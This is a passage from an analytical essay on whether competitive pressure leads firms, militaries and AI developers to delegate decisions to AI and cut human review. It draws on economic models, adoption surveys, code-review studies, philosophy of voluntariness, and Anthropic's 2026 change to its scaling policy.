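Free entry does not correct the problem, because new firms divide the market further. An exception can arise when d is greater than s, integration costs nothing, and entering the market is moderately expensive. Newcomers may then stay out because one more firm would lead every firm to automate, in which case the existing firms keep their workers. Falling wages also discourage automation, but remove the incentive entirely only when workers cost little more than the AI.

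A tax on each automated task would change a firm's decision directly. In the example, the tax would be 31.5, the part of the lost spending that falls on the other nine firms. Each firm would then face the full 35 and stop at 35% of tasks. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as displaced workers recovered more of their income. If they moved into jobs that paid better than their old ones, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be needed instead. If only one country taxed automation, it might drive automation abroad.

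In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that only a tax could eliminate the excess. They dropped the word "only" from a later abstract, which Ganz (2026) quotes in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, but still wrote that the other measures cannot eliminate it. Ganz sees in their model Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into choices that make sense for each of them but damage the conditions they all depend on.

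### How far the model reaches

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their model's simplifications understate the problem, since layoffs in one sector would also reduce spending in others. Other omissions, such as the lack of a central bank, overstate it. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) also starts from the observation that a firm that automates ignores the sales its rivals lose. In its model, a central bank that maintains full employment can turn the resulting slump into a boom, in which workers eventually consume more than before even though their share of income has fallen.

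Fornaro and Wolf find that this policy raises inflation at first, and that the central bank may later be unable to cut interest rates far enough. They suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. In the Layoff Trap's terms, these policies would help displaced workers recover their income, which makes d smaller. That would weaken the case for an automation tax, but it would not be evidence that firms count the harm they do to each other.

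In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Josh Hendrickson (2026) argues against the idea that machines will take all the work. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should produce whatever requires them to give up the least other output. In his example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana, while Adam gives up 4, so Adam still has a reason to grow carrots. This is a good reply to anyone who expects no work to be left for people. It is less effective against the Layoff Trap, which requires only that displaced workers earn less than before for a period, because comparative advantage does not guarantee their old wages.

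The evidence so far does not show such a period on a large scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year. According to 余, American employers announced about 617,000 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and cited AI for nearly a fifth of them. Unemployment was 4.1% in October.

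Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale their model requires, and describe their result as a structural vulnerability that may never become a crisis. They say the sign of it would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, especially in industries with many small competitors. 余 reports that Meta's revenue rose 26% in a year while its workforce shrank by 15%. This is little evidence either way, because revenue is not profit and Meta is a dominant company, the kind for which the model predicts the least excess automation.

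The model supports the reasoning about the insurers but not the figures. It shows that well-informed firms can delegate too much even when the AI works as intended. But the harm in the model comes from customers' lost wages, while the insurers' harm comes from uncaught mistakes, which someone would have to measure separately.

### Delegating to change what rivals do

In all these cases, firms delegate because a machine saves them money or works faster. A firm can also gain from an agent that is no cheaper and no more skilled than its owner, because the agent's instructions change how rivals behave. Schelling recognised in 1960 that a party can benefit from binding itself to act against its apparent interest, and John Vickers applied the idea to firms and their managers in 1985. Fershtman and Judd then asked what incentives competing owners would give their managers in *Equilibrium Incentives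 in Oligopoly* (1987).

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 a unit, and the price is 100 minus the number of units they sell between them. If both owners maximise profit, each makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each firm earns 400. Now one owner hands production to a program and instructs it to act as if a unit cost only 25. The rival knows the program will produce a lot, so it cuts its own output to keep the price from falling further. The program makes 30 units and the rival 15, at a price of 55. At the true cost of 40 a unit, the first firm now earns 450 and the rival 225.

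The rival can do the same. If both firms use such a program, each makes 25 units, the price falls to 50, and each earns 250. Each owner does better with the program whatever the other does, earning 450 instead of 400 if the rival doesn't use one and 250 instead of 225 if it does. Both therefore delegate, and both earn less than the 400 they started with. This is the same dilemma the insurers faced, but without any saving on staff. Nobody wants this result if we count only the owners, but customers prefer it because they pay 50 instead of 60.

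Fershtman and Judd find that when firms compete by setting prices, owners do the opposite and reward their managers less for extra sales than those sales add to profit. The managers then keep prices high, which encourages rivals to raise theirs. Both firms can gain from this kind of delegation, while their customers pay higher prices. Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners will generally distort an agent's incentives when it competes with other owners' agents, but the distortion does not always leave the firms worse off.

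Sourbut, Hammond and Wood would say that a machine has a control problem if it departs from its owner's preferences. An owner can arrange such a departure deliberately to influence rivals, but this works only if rivals can see the machine's instructions and believe that nobody will override them. For example, an insurer could program its pricing system to match any rival's cut within a minute, to discourage rivals from cutting. Rivals would be less discouraged if they knew that a manager reviewed every price change. The insurer might therefore remove the manager even if the manager cost nothing, and a subsidy for human review would not change that decision.

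## Evidence that competition drives delegation

Suppose a regulator finds that all ten insurers now let software settle doubtful claims. That alone doesn't show that competition led them to delegate, since a company with no rivals would also adopt a cheaper way to settle claims. The regulator would also have to look inside the companies to learn whether anyone still checks the results.

In the invented market, the regulator could work out from the figures that competition leads the ten insurers to drop their reviewers, because a single insurer that bore all the losses itself would keep its reviewers. Real companies rarely publish such figures, and most of the evidence on AI adoption is enough to answer only one of her questions.

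### How much firms delegate

*Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) summarises figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, showing that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten people used AI in 2025. In Germany, the share was 26%. Larger firms were much more likely to use AI. In Germany, 57% of enterprises with 250 or more people used it, compared with 23% of those with 10 to 49. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that the share of firms using AI grew from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

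Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, uses a survey of about 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries from the end of 2025. In that survey, 30% of firms reported no use of AI, 32% used it very infrequently, 29% moderately and 9% significantly. The surveys differ in their questions and samples, but the answers about intensity suggest that a headline figure depends heavily on whether it includes occasional users. None of these figures measures delegation, because a firm counts as using AI whether its staff polish emails with a chatbot or its software refuses insurance claims.

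*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that EconoTimes summarised, is the best source on what happens inside firms. It reports dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, in health care, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. Across these industries, people moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Doctors who had once written replies to patients now edited drafts. At Epsilon, the study's name for one insurer, field agents had searched manuals to judge a property's risk, but the company planned to have them review an assessment put together by software instead.

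Here a person still checks the delegated work. Armstrong and Shah found that the checking could be tedious or highly skilled, depending on how the employer designed the job. Their findings may not hold across the wider economy, because they mainly studied large, established companies that wanted to share their experiences with AI. Many interviewees were managers, who may describe a review step more favourably than the people who carry it out.

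### The reasons executives give

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote his prediction that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion".

Dorsey's statement doesn't describe a race, though people often have statements like it in mind when they speak of one. He predicted that other companies would find the same savings, but he did not say that Block would have suffered by keeping its staff while they cut theirs. Cheaper software can lead many companies to cut jobs at about the same time without any of them responding to the others. The number of people dismissed is also a poor measure of how many decisions passed to AI, and an executive who is cutting jobs may prefer to credit new technology rather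 than admit to having hired too many people.

Many of the companies Armstrong and Shah studied had led their industries for decades and feared that newcomers using AI would overtake them, so they experimented quickly. One insurer, called Lambda in the study, ordered an internal AI platform in April 2023 and wanted it ready by 1 May.

The same companies also had reasons other than competition to adopt AI. Some bought approved tools because they assumed that their employees would use AI anyway and wanted them to do so safely. The drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb wanted to cut the time it takes to prepare an application for a new medicine from about six months to three or four. Earlier approval would bring earlier sales even if the company had no rivals. The most mature projects addressed problems that the companies had been trying to solve before generative AI existed. Even Lambda, which was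 in a hurry, put only about 30 of more than 300 proposed uses into operation. The companies seem to have started sooner because of rivalry, but chosen which uses to keep based on the savings.

### Telling firms what their rivals do

Firms in the same industry often adopt a technology at about the same time, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether they are following each other or responding to the same falling price. Economists have tried to separate these explanations by giving some firms, but not others, accurate information about their rivals.

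Baumann and colleagues asked each firm to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI in its own country, and in Germany, France and Italy. Firms guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country. The researchers then gave the true figures to a random half of the firms. Those firms planned to put 10.1% of their next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.3% for the other firms.

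The researchers also used the size of each firm's mistake to estimate how strongly it responds to its peers. When the share of similar domestic firms that a firm expected to invest in AI rose by 10 percentage points, the firm raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 5.7 percentage points. News about foreign firms had no detectable effect. Because the researchers randomly chose which firms received the figures, this is good evidence that a firm's plans for AI depend on what it believes its peers are doing.

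Copying among firms is weaker evidence of competitive pressure, because a firm can have two reasons to copy its peers. An insurer that hears that eight rivals have automated their claims may fear losing customers to them, and may also conclude that the software works. Baumann and colleagues tested for competitive fear by comparing markets. The estimated response to peers was about twice as strong where many firms shared a market (0.80) as where a few large ones dominated it (0.42). This is consistent with firms worrying about falling behind, but the researchers warn that the 0.80 estimate is statistically fragile.

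*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on about 3,000 Italian firms, covering both AI and robots. Accurate news about competitors raised the share of firms planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The effect on robot adoption plans was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, the opposite of the European pattern, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

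The two results on AI can be reconciled. The Italian result is about whether a firm would adopt AI. The European experiment found a clear effect on how much firms planned to spend, but its estimate of the effect on whether they would spend anything was too imprecise to support a conclusion. Among firms that received no news, 78% already planned to invest in AI. News about rivals may therefore do more to speed up investment by firms that have already started than to get other firms to start.

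Firms also don't always do what they plan. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave German firms information about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry, then followed them. When the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, the information made the firm more likely to have adopted AI a year later. But it did so by raising people's estimates of how productive AI could be, which looks more like learning than fear. The clearest competitive response was that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors also used it. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business, which would be an odd reaction if the news had mainly frightened them.

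### What happens to human checking

None of these experiments measured whether anyone still checked the AI's work. Software companies are the best place to find out, because their systems record who reviewed each change to the code. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per person within twelve months. The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and measured the change against colleagues whose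 use of AI did not change in the same month.

The company met its target after ten months. Developers' own use of AI explains an increase of about 1.5 times on the strictest estimate. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

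These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. If 11% of changes once went without human review, and later 32% of about three times as many did, the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The company's staff also reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, even though these made up a smaller share of the total.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Some of the missing reviews may have been a waste of time, but a count of reversals misses faults that cause trouble later or make the code harder to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. The result still matters for the insurers' case, which assumes that dropping review does serious damage, because nobody has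 yet found such damage at this company.

The study also doesn't show that a rival caused the decline in review. An executive set the target, and the researchers had no data on the company's competitors. Competition may explain why he set it, but even a monopolist would run short of reviewers if its programmers suddenly produced three times as many changes. The researchers mention two other firms where management pressed staff to use AI. Shopify made it a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not use it. In both cases, the pressure on employees came from their employer.

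Human review has not fallen everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,100 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their changes were therefore already reviewed less often than other people's before AI agents came into use.

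Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described events in a similar order to those at He and colleagues' company. The amount of code grew first, which seems to have pushed them towards AI review. Between 39% and 46% used AI to write review comments with a person overseeing it, while 13% to 23% let AI write them unsupervised.

A record that someone approved a decision may also overstate how much checking took place. Tony Bader argues in the World Economic Forum article that a recruiter who approves a shortlist has less control than it seems if AI ranked the candidates and removed the rest. Bader offers no measurements, and the closest thing to a measurement is the approvals without comment at the company in He and colleagues' study. But a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the change closely.

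### High-frequency trading and petrol prices

Two older markets offer better measurements of how automated rivals affect each other, though both studies used data from before today's AI systems.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied 43 days of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary trading records show only successful orders, but the researchers also obtained the failed messages, so they could see who had raced to make the same trade and arrived too late. For a typical share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies, a race took place about once a minute and most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms made up more than 80% of the winners and losers. The researchers estimated that about 5 billion dollars a year was at stake in these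 races across the world's stock markets.

No person can approve a trade in that time, so people have to supervise by setting limits beforehand and examining the results afterwards. Rivalry matters here because a trader with no competitors would gain nothing by being a few millionths of a second faster. But the firms in the study had already automated their trading. The study explains why they keep paying for more speed, but it does not establish whether they first replaced human traders because of rivals or because computers were cheaper.

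*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, first circulated in 2020, found a different result in the German petrol market. German stations must report their price changes, so researchers can follow every price. The researchers could not see which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as when a station began to change its prices more often and react faster to its neighbours. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

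In the 2020 version, adopting the software raised the margin between a station's price and its costs by about 9%, but only where the station had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

A rival's adoption clearly changed what the software was worth, but there is little sign of a penalty for staying out. A station whose only neighbour had automated did not lose margin as a result, so it had no need to follow in self-defence. It did have an incentive to follow, because both stations earned more once both had the software, at their customers' expense. The study measures how adoption affected margins, not how one station's adoption affected its neighbour's decision, so it cannot show that stations copied each other. It does show that competitors can both gain by delegating, as Fershtman and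 Judd's model predicts for firms that compete on price.

### A military race

Governments state the competitive argument more openly than most companies do. On 9 January 2026, the United States Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda on AI and innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memorandum describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It also tells the department to treat how fast it adopts AI as a decisive measure.

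Agent Network, one of seven leading projects in the Department of War's (2026) strategy, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the wider initiative as changing who holds decision-making authority.

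The department has actually delegated less, at least on paper. The strategy orders development and experiments, and "decision support" leaves the decision with an officer. It does not give an AI agent the authority to choose a target or fire. But it does loosen the checks on a system before it enters service. GovCIO Media reports that a new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. A commander might still approve every strike, but using software that had passed fewer tests.

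The strategy is good evidence that officials used a race to justify moving faster, but not that an adversary's speed caused the change. It also lists outdated computer systems and bureaucratic obstacles as problems, which a military without rivals would also want to fix. Aguirre's example of a commander who delegates because the enemy decides faster remains a plausible prediction rather than a documented case.

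### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence that competition drives delegation comes from high-frequency trading, where speed is worth paying for only because others are fast. The European experiment shows that ordinary firms' beliefs about domestic peers change their plans to invest in AI, though some of that effect may reflect learning from peers rather than competition. So far, it is only an assertion that competition caused Block's layoffs, the fall in human code review or the Pentagon's new strategy. No study described here measures rivalry, delegation and human checking together.

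Experiments that tell firms about their rivals can also miss the effect of competition, since they detect it only if a firm changes its behaviour when its rivals change theirs. The ten insurers would not, because dropping review is each one's best choice whatever the others do. A researcher who ran the European experiment on them would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that competition played no part in their decision to drop review. The same would be true of the firms in the Layoff Trap model.

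A better study would vary the number of competitors as well as what they do. Suppose insurers sell policies in many separate regions, with the same software available in all of them and a local team of reviewers in each. Some regions have one insurer, some have two and others have ten. If the insurers' case is realistic, review should survive where one or two companies bear most of the cost of their own mistakes, and disappear where ten companies share it. If review disappears everywhere, the cause is that the software is cheaper, not competition. Because regions also differ in other ways, researchers would do best to follow the same regions before and after a merger between national insurers that happened to overlap in some of them.

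The regulator could add a second test by approving the use of unreviewed software one region at a time, in random order, for every company except one that already had permission everywhere. That company would know the software's quality equally well in every region. If it cut its reviewers sooner in the regions where its rivals had just received permission, learning could not explain the difference, but fear of falling behind probably would. In both tests, the researchers would need to record how many doubtful claims a person read, how long they spent on each, and how often they overturned the software, not just the number of approvals.

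Researchers can't randomly assign adversaries to armies, but they could compare tasks within one military. An enemy's speed matters a great deal in missile defence and hardly at all in payroll. If the military stopped requiring human approval in missile defence but kept requiring it in payroll, despite similar savings and equally reliable software, that would give some support to the argument that pressure to match an enemy's speed drives delegation. If it dropped the requirement in both at the same rate, cost or convenience would be the more likely explanation.

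## Whether delegation under competitive pressure is voluntary

A company that delegates because its rivals have still makes a decision, and its directors could vote the other way. Some philosophers would call that decision voluntary however bad the consequences of refusing would be. Others would say that the company had no real choice if refusing would have ruined it.

A small change to the insurers' case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose one of the ten insurers has weak finances and can survive losing at most 7 million a year. Its nine rivals have dropped review, so it loses 9 million a year if it keeps its reviewers and 6 million if it dismisses them. Keeping them would bankrupt it. The other nine have large reserves and could survive either loss.

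### Four tests of a free choice

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people's actions make a choice non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on who is most desirable. The most desirable man and woman marry each other, then the next two, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or nobody. Both would have preferred someone else, but everyone before them acted within their rights, so Nozick considers their choice voluntary. The weak insurer's rivals were also entitled to dismiss their own staff, so by this test the weak insurer delegates voluntarily.

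Under this test, whether a choice is voluntary depends on a prior judgement about rights. If the ten companies had signed a binding contract to keep their reviewers and nine had broken it, the weak insurer would face the same figures, but its choice would count as non-voluntary. The test therefore cannot help a regulator decide whether companies *should* be free to drop review, because she has to answer that question before she can apply it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen added that if rights settle whether someone is forced, a justly imprisoned murderer is not forced to stay in prison, which is hard to believe.

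Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, criticised Nozick's account and began to develop her own, in which a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells Olsaretti's example of two women. Daisy is free to leave her city, but she stays non-voluntarily, because it lies in a desert that would kill her if she tried to cross it. Wendy is not free to leave hers, because it has a fence that nobody can get through, but she stays voluntarily, since she is happy there and would stay anyway.

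Whether an option is acceptable does not depend on the chooser's tastes. Olsaretti judges options by their effect on well-being, and going without food or shelter is clearly unacceptable by that standard. Colburn proposes that an option is unacceptable if it would seriously harm the chooser or people whose welfare she treats as her own. He adds that an option does not become unacceptable just because another is much better. The nine solvent insurers therefore delegate voluntarily, although each would lose 3 million a year by keeping its reviewers. Even bankruptcy may not count as serious harm, since a company does not need food or shelter. An owner who has mortgaged her house to keep the weak insurer going would be seriously harmed, but an investment fund with shares in a thousand companies would be barely affected.

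Whether delegation is voluntary also depends on motive. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that on Olsaretti's account, someone who would have made the same choice with acceptable alternatives is not forced. Each insurer gains 3 million by dropping review even when all nine rivals keep it, so a board that cares only about money would have dismissed its reviewers even in a safe market. Oddly, its delegation is therefore voluntary even when the company is close to bankruptcy. Only a board that would have kept its reviewers if the company could survive doing so delegates non-voluntarily.

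A mistaken belief can also make a choice non-voluntary. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. A board that delegates to AI because it wrongly expects bankruptcy otherwise is in the same position, and it could choose voluntarily again if it had accurate figures about its rivals.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) has a narrower subject, and holds that one person coerces another by making a wrongful proposal that leaves the other no reasonable alternative but to accept. A robber does this, but a surgeon who offers to amputate a leg to save a patient's life does not, because the offer is not wrongful. The patient's consent is valid even without a reasonable alternative. By this test, nobody coerced the weak insurer, because none of its nine rivals proposed anything to it. The rivals would prefer it to keep its reviewers, since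 each rival loses another 1 million when it drops them.

This difference affects which contracts are binding. Bornschein objects that if the law refused to enforce agreements people made because they had no acceptable alternative, very poor people could not make binding agreements even with each other, and would find it harder to escape poverty. Similarly, the weak insurer would struggle to buy software on credit if it could later disown the contract as forced. On Wertheimer's account, the contract would be binding because the supplier did nothing wrong.

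Cohen thought that circumstances could force people to act without anyone threatening or wronging them. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he wrote that most workers face "a structure generated by a history of market transactions" that forces them to work for somebody. In his sense, people are forced when they have no acceptable alternative, even if they still make a choice. By that definition, the weak insurer's directors are forced to delegate even though they deliberate, vote and sign.

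| Account | What makes a choice unfree | Weak insurer that would have dropped review anyway | Weak insurer that wanted to keep review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Others narrowed the options by acting outside their rights | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Olsaretti | The chooser acts because no alternative seems acceptable | Voluntary | Non-voluntary, if bankruptcy would seriously harm people |
| Wertheimer | Someone makes a wrongful proposal that leaves no reasonable alternative | Not coerced | Not coerced |
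| Cohen | There is no acceptable alternative | Forced, if bankruptcy is unacceptable | Forced, if bankruptcy is unacceptable |

Wertheimer and Cohen can both be right, because circumstances can force a company to do something that nobody coerced it into. But Nozick and Olsaretti contradict each other, and Olsaretti's account is more useful here because it distinguishes between two boards that a regulator should treat differently. The board that wanted to keep its reviewers might restore them once enough rivals did, while the other would need a rule or a charge to make it restore them.

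### Whose choice it was

"The insurer chose" is shorthand for a vote by a few directors. The shareholders elected those directors and can sell their shares, although people who own shares through a pension fund may not know it. The chief executive took part in the decision, but she might have lost her job by opposing it.

The reviewers lost their jobs without a vote. The employees who remain can resign, but that does not give them a say in how the company uses AI.

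Customers agreed to a policy whose terms probably never mentioned human reviewers. Once all ten companies have dropped review, a dissatisfied customer cannot switch to an insurer that still has it, and drivers cannot go without insurance in countries where it is compulsory. Dropping review also affects people who are not customers. A cyclist knocked down by an insured driver has to claim from the driver's company, and its software may refuse her claim even though she chose neither the company nor the software.

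Elections give citizens little choice over this delegation. They could vote for a government that requires human review, but a vote for a party covers hundreds of issues, and few voters will have heard of this one. The directors of the nine solvent companies delegated voluntarily, but the cyclist did not, so it would be misleading to say that humanity did.

### Agreeing to each step

Even the directors did not agree to the final result. Suppose the ten companies drop review one at a time. Each board improves its own company's position by 3 million when it votes, but after ten votes every company is 6 million worse off than at the start. Each board voted only on its own company's step, and none would have agreed to all ten.

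Something similar can happen over time within one company. An insurer with fifty reviewers might cut five posts a year, with the directors comparing each proposal to the previous year's staffing rather than to the original fifty. The first cut may remove only duplicated work, but the ninth leaves five people, who may be too few to train a newcomer. A director could vote for every cut without ever deciding to make the company unable to check its software.

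Colburn discusses a heavy drinker who would die from years of drinking but probably not from one more drink. He concludes that the drinker's decision to stop is voluntary, because only the choice the drinker faces now counts, and having a drink today is an acceptable alternative. By the same reasoning, a company that expects to fail in ten years unless it delegates acts voluntarily if it delegates today. But harm can build up through steps that each look harmless, so the company may face an unacceptable alternative only after it has taken most of those steps.

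Someone who foresees the result of a series of steps and keeps taking them has arguably accepted that result. It is fair to say this of the director who voted for every cut, because she could have stopped at any point. It is less fair to say it of the ten boards, because each could foresee what the other nine would do but had no vote on their decisions.

### Domination without a dominator

Some political theorists would say that the weak insurer lacks freedom even if its choice was voluntary, because it depends on a power it cannot influence. In republican political theory, *domination* means living under someone else's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes.

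In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), William Clare Roberts reads Marx as applying this idea to markets. People who live by selling things, including capitalists, depend on prices that result from the decisions of countless others, who don't have to answer for the effects. A mill owner who would like to shorten the working day may be unable to afford it while competing mills run for fourteen hours. On this reading, everyone in the market is dominated without having a particular master.

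Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) did much to revive this tradition, holds that only a person or a group able to act as a single agent can dominate others, which rules out a system or network. The weak insurer's nine rivals never decided anything together, so on his view they do not dominate it as a group.

No single competitor had the weak insurer in its power either. Each cost it only 1 million, and none could have saved it by keeping its own reviewers, since the insurer would still have lost 8 million. The government is an agent and could have protected the insurer, but failing to protect someone is different from dominating them. Pettit's objection therefore counts more against the word "domination" than against the facts Roberts emphasises, because people can depend on a process that nobody directs.

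### Why technological change can look inevitable

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology follows its own path and societies have to adapt. Its critics reply that people design technologies and decide whether to use them. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that both views can be right at different scales. Close up, people make choices, but over long periods and across many societies, military and economic competition can push those choices towards the same result. Dafoe calls this explanation "military–economic adaptationism".

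The process works by selection. Some choices about a technology make a group richer or stronger, and groups that chose otherwise then shrink, fall to a rival or copy the successful ones. Japan's history fits this pattern. Its rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries while they faced little military threat from abroad, but the country industrialised within decades after American warships arrived in 1853.

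Suppose the weak insurer's directors refuse on principle to dismiss their reviewers. Their company loses 9 million a year while each rival loses 5 million, and it goes bankrupt. Every board had a choice, but the only company that kept its reviewers no longer exists. A historian who later finds nine insurers, all without reviewers, might overlook this and conclude that the software made human review obsolete.

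Competition limits a firm's choice only to the extent that it penalizes firms that don't delegate. The nine solvent insurers would have survived if they had kept their reviewers, so selection doesn't explain their decision to drop them, which they made for the 3 million. A law requiring a minimum amount of review would have removed the penalty for not delegating, even for the weak insurer. When executives call delegation inevitable, they may mean only that it is likely under the current rules.

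### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, dropped a safety commitment, citing its competitors' likely behaviour as a reason. The case is a good test because Anthropic explained its reasons at length, although the company was not handing decisions to an AI system.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that commitment but kept the existing safeguards.

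Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic had put the existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

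Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He says they created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting otherwise could have halted the company's work. He also denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some rivals would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so his denial holds only if those rivals would prefer a race even to a pause that everyone joined.

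By Nozick's test, Anthropic acted voluntarily, because its competitors were within their rights to build models. They did not coerce it either, because coercion requires a threat and no competitor made one. The Pentagon came closer to threatening it. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that the company was fighting the Pentagon that same week over limits on military use, and links to a report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had warned the company to let the military use its technology as the military saw fit. A warning from an official who can punish refusal could be coercive in Wertheimer's sense if it is wrongful. Competition can harm a company just as much without anyone making a proposal.

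Olsaretti's test is harder to apply. Anthropic's stated objection to pausing was mainly moral: the world could become less safe. Colburn counts only serious harm to the chooser and those close to her, so for him the choice was voluntary. Olsaretti's reply to him, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, argues that the moral character of the options should count too. On that view, the choice could be non-voluntary if Anthropic made it because pausing really was morally unacceptable. Karnofsky's enthusiasm for the new policy suggests that the choice was voluntary, although he allows that slowing down might be right if other developers did the same.

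Anthropic could also have kept its commitment until a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, when the old policy would have let it lower its own. Williams and Freund think this would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding, and they prefer an open change. But they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

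Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, saying that people had relied on the commitment, though he agrees that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the commitment later. The new policy allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first, whereas the old exception allowed it to follow a reckless rival. He also writes that "endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences". If he is right, Anthropic was adding to the pressure on other developers while citing that pressure as its reason for the change.

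Later events suggest that the company had room for some restraint. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. But a six-week delay is a weak test of Karnofsky's worry, which was about pauses that might last years.

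Competition therefore gave Anthropic a reason to drop its commitment, but the evidence does not show that it had no acceptable alternative in February. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. The second promise resembles a move in an assurance game, because Anthropic offers restraint if it has strong evidence that its competitors are also showing restraint.

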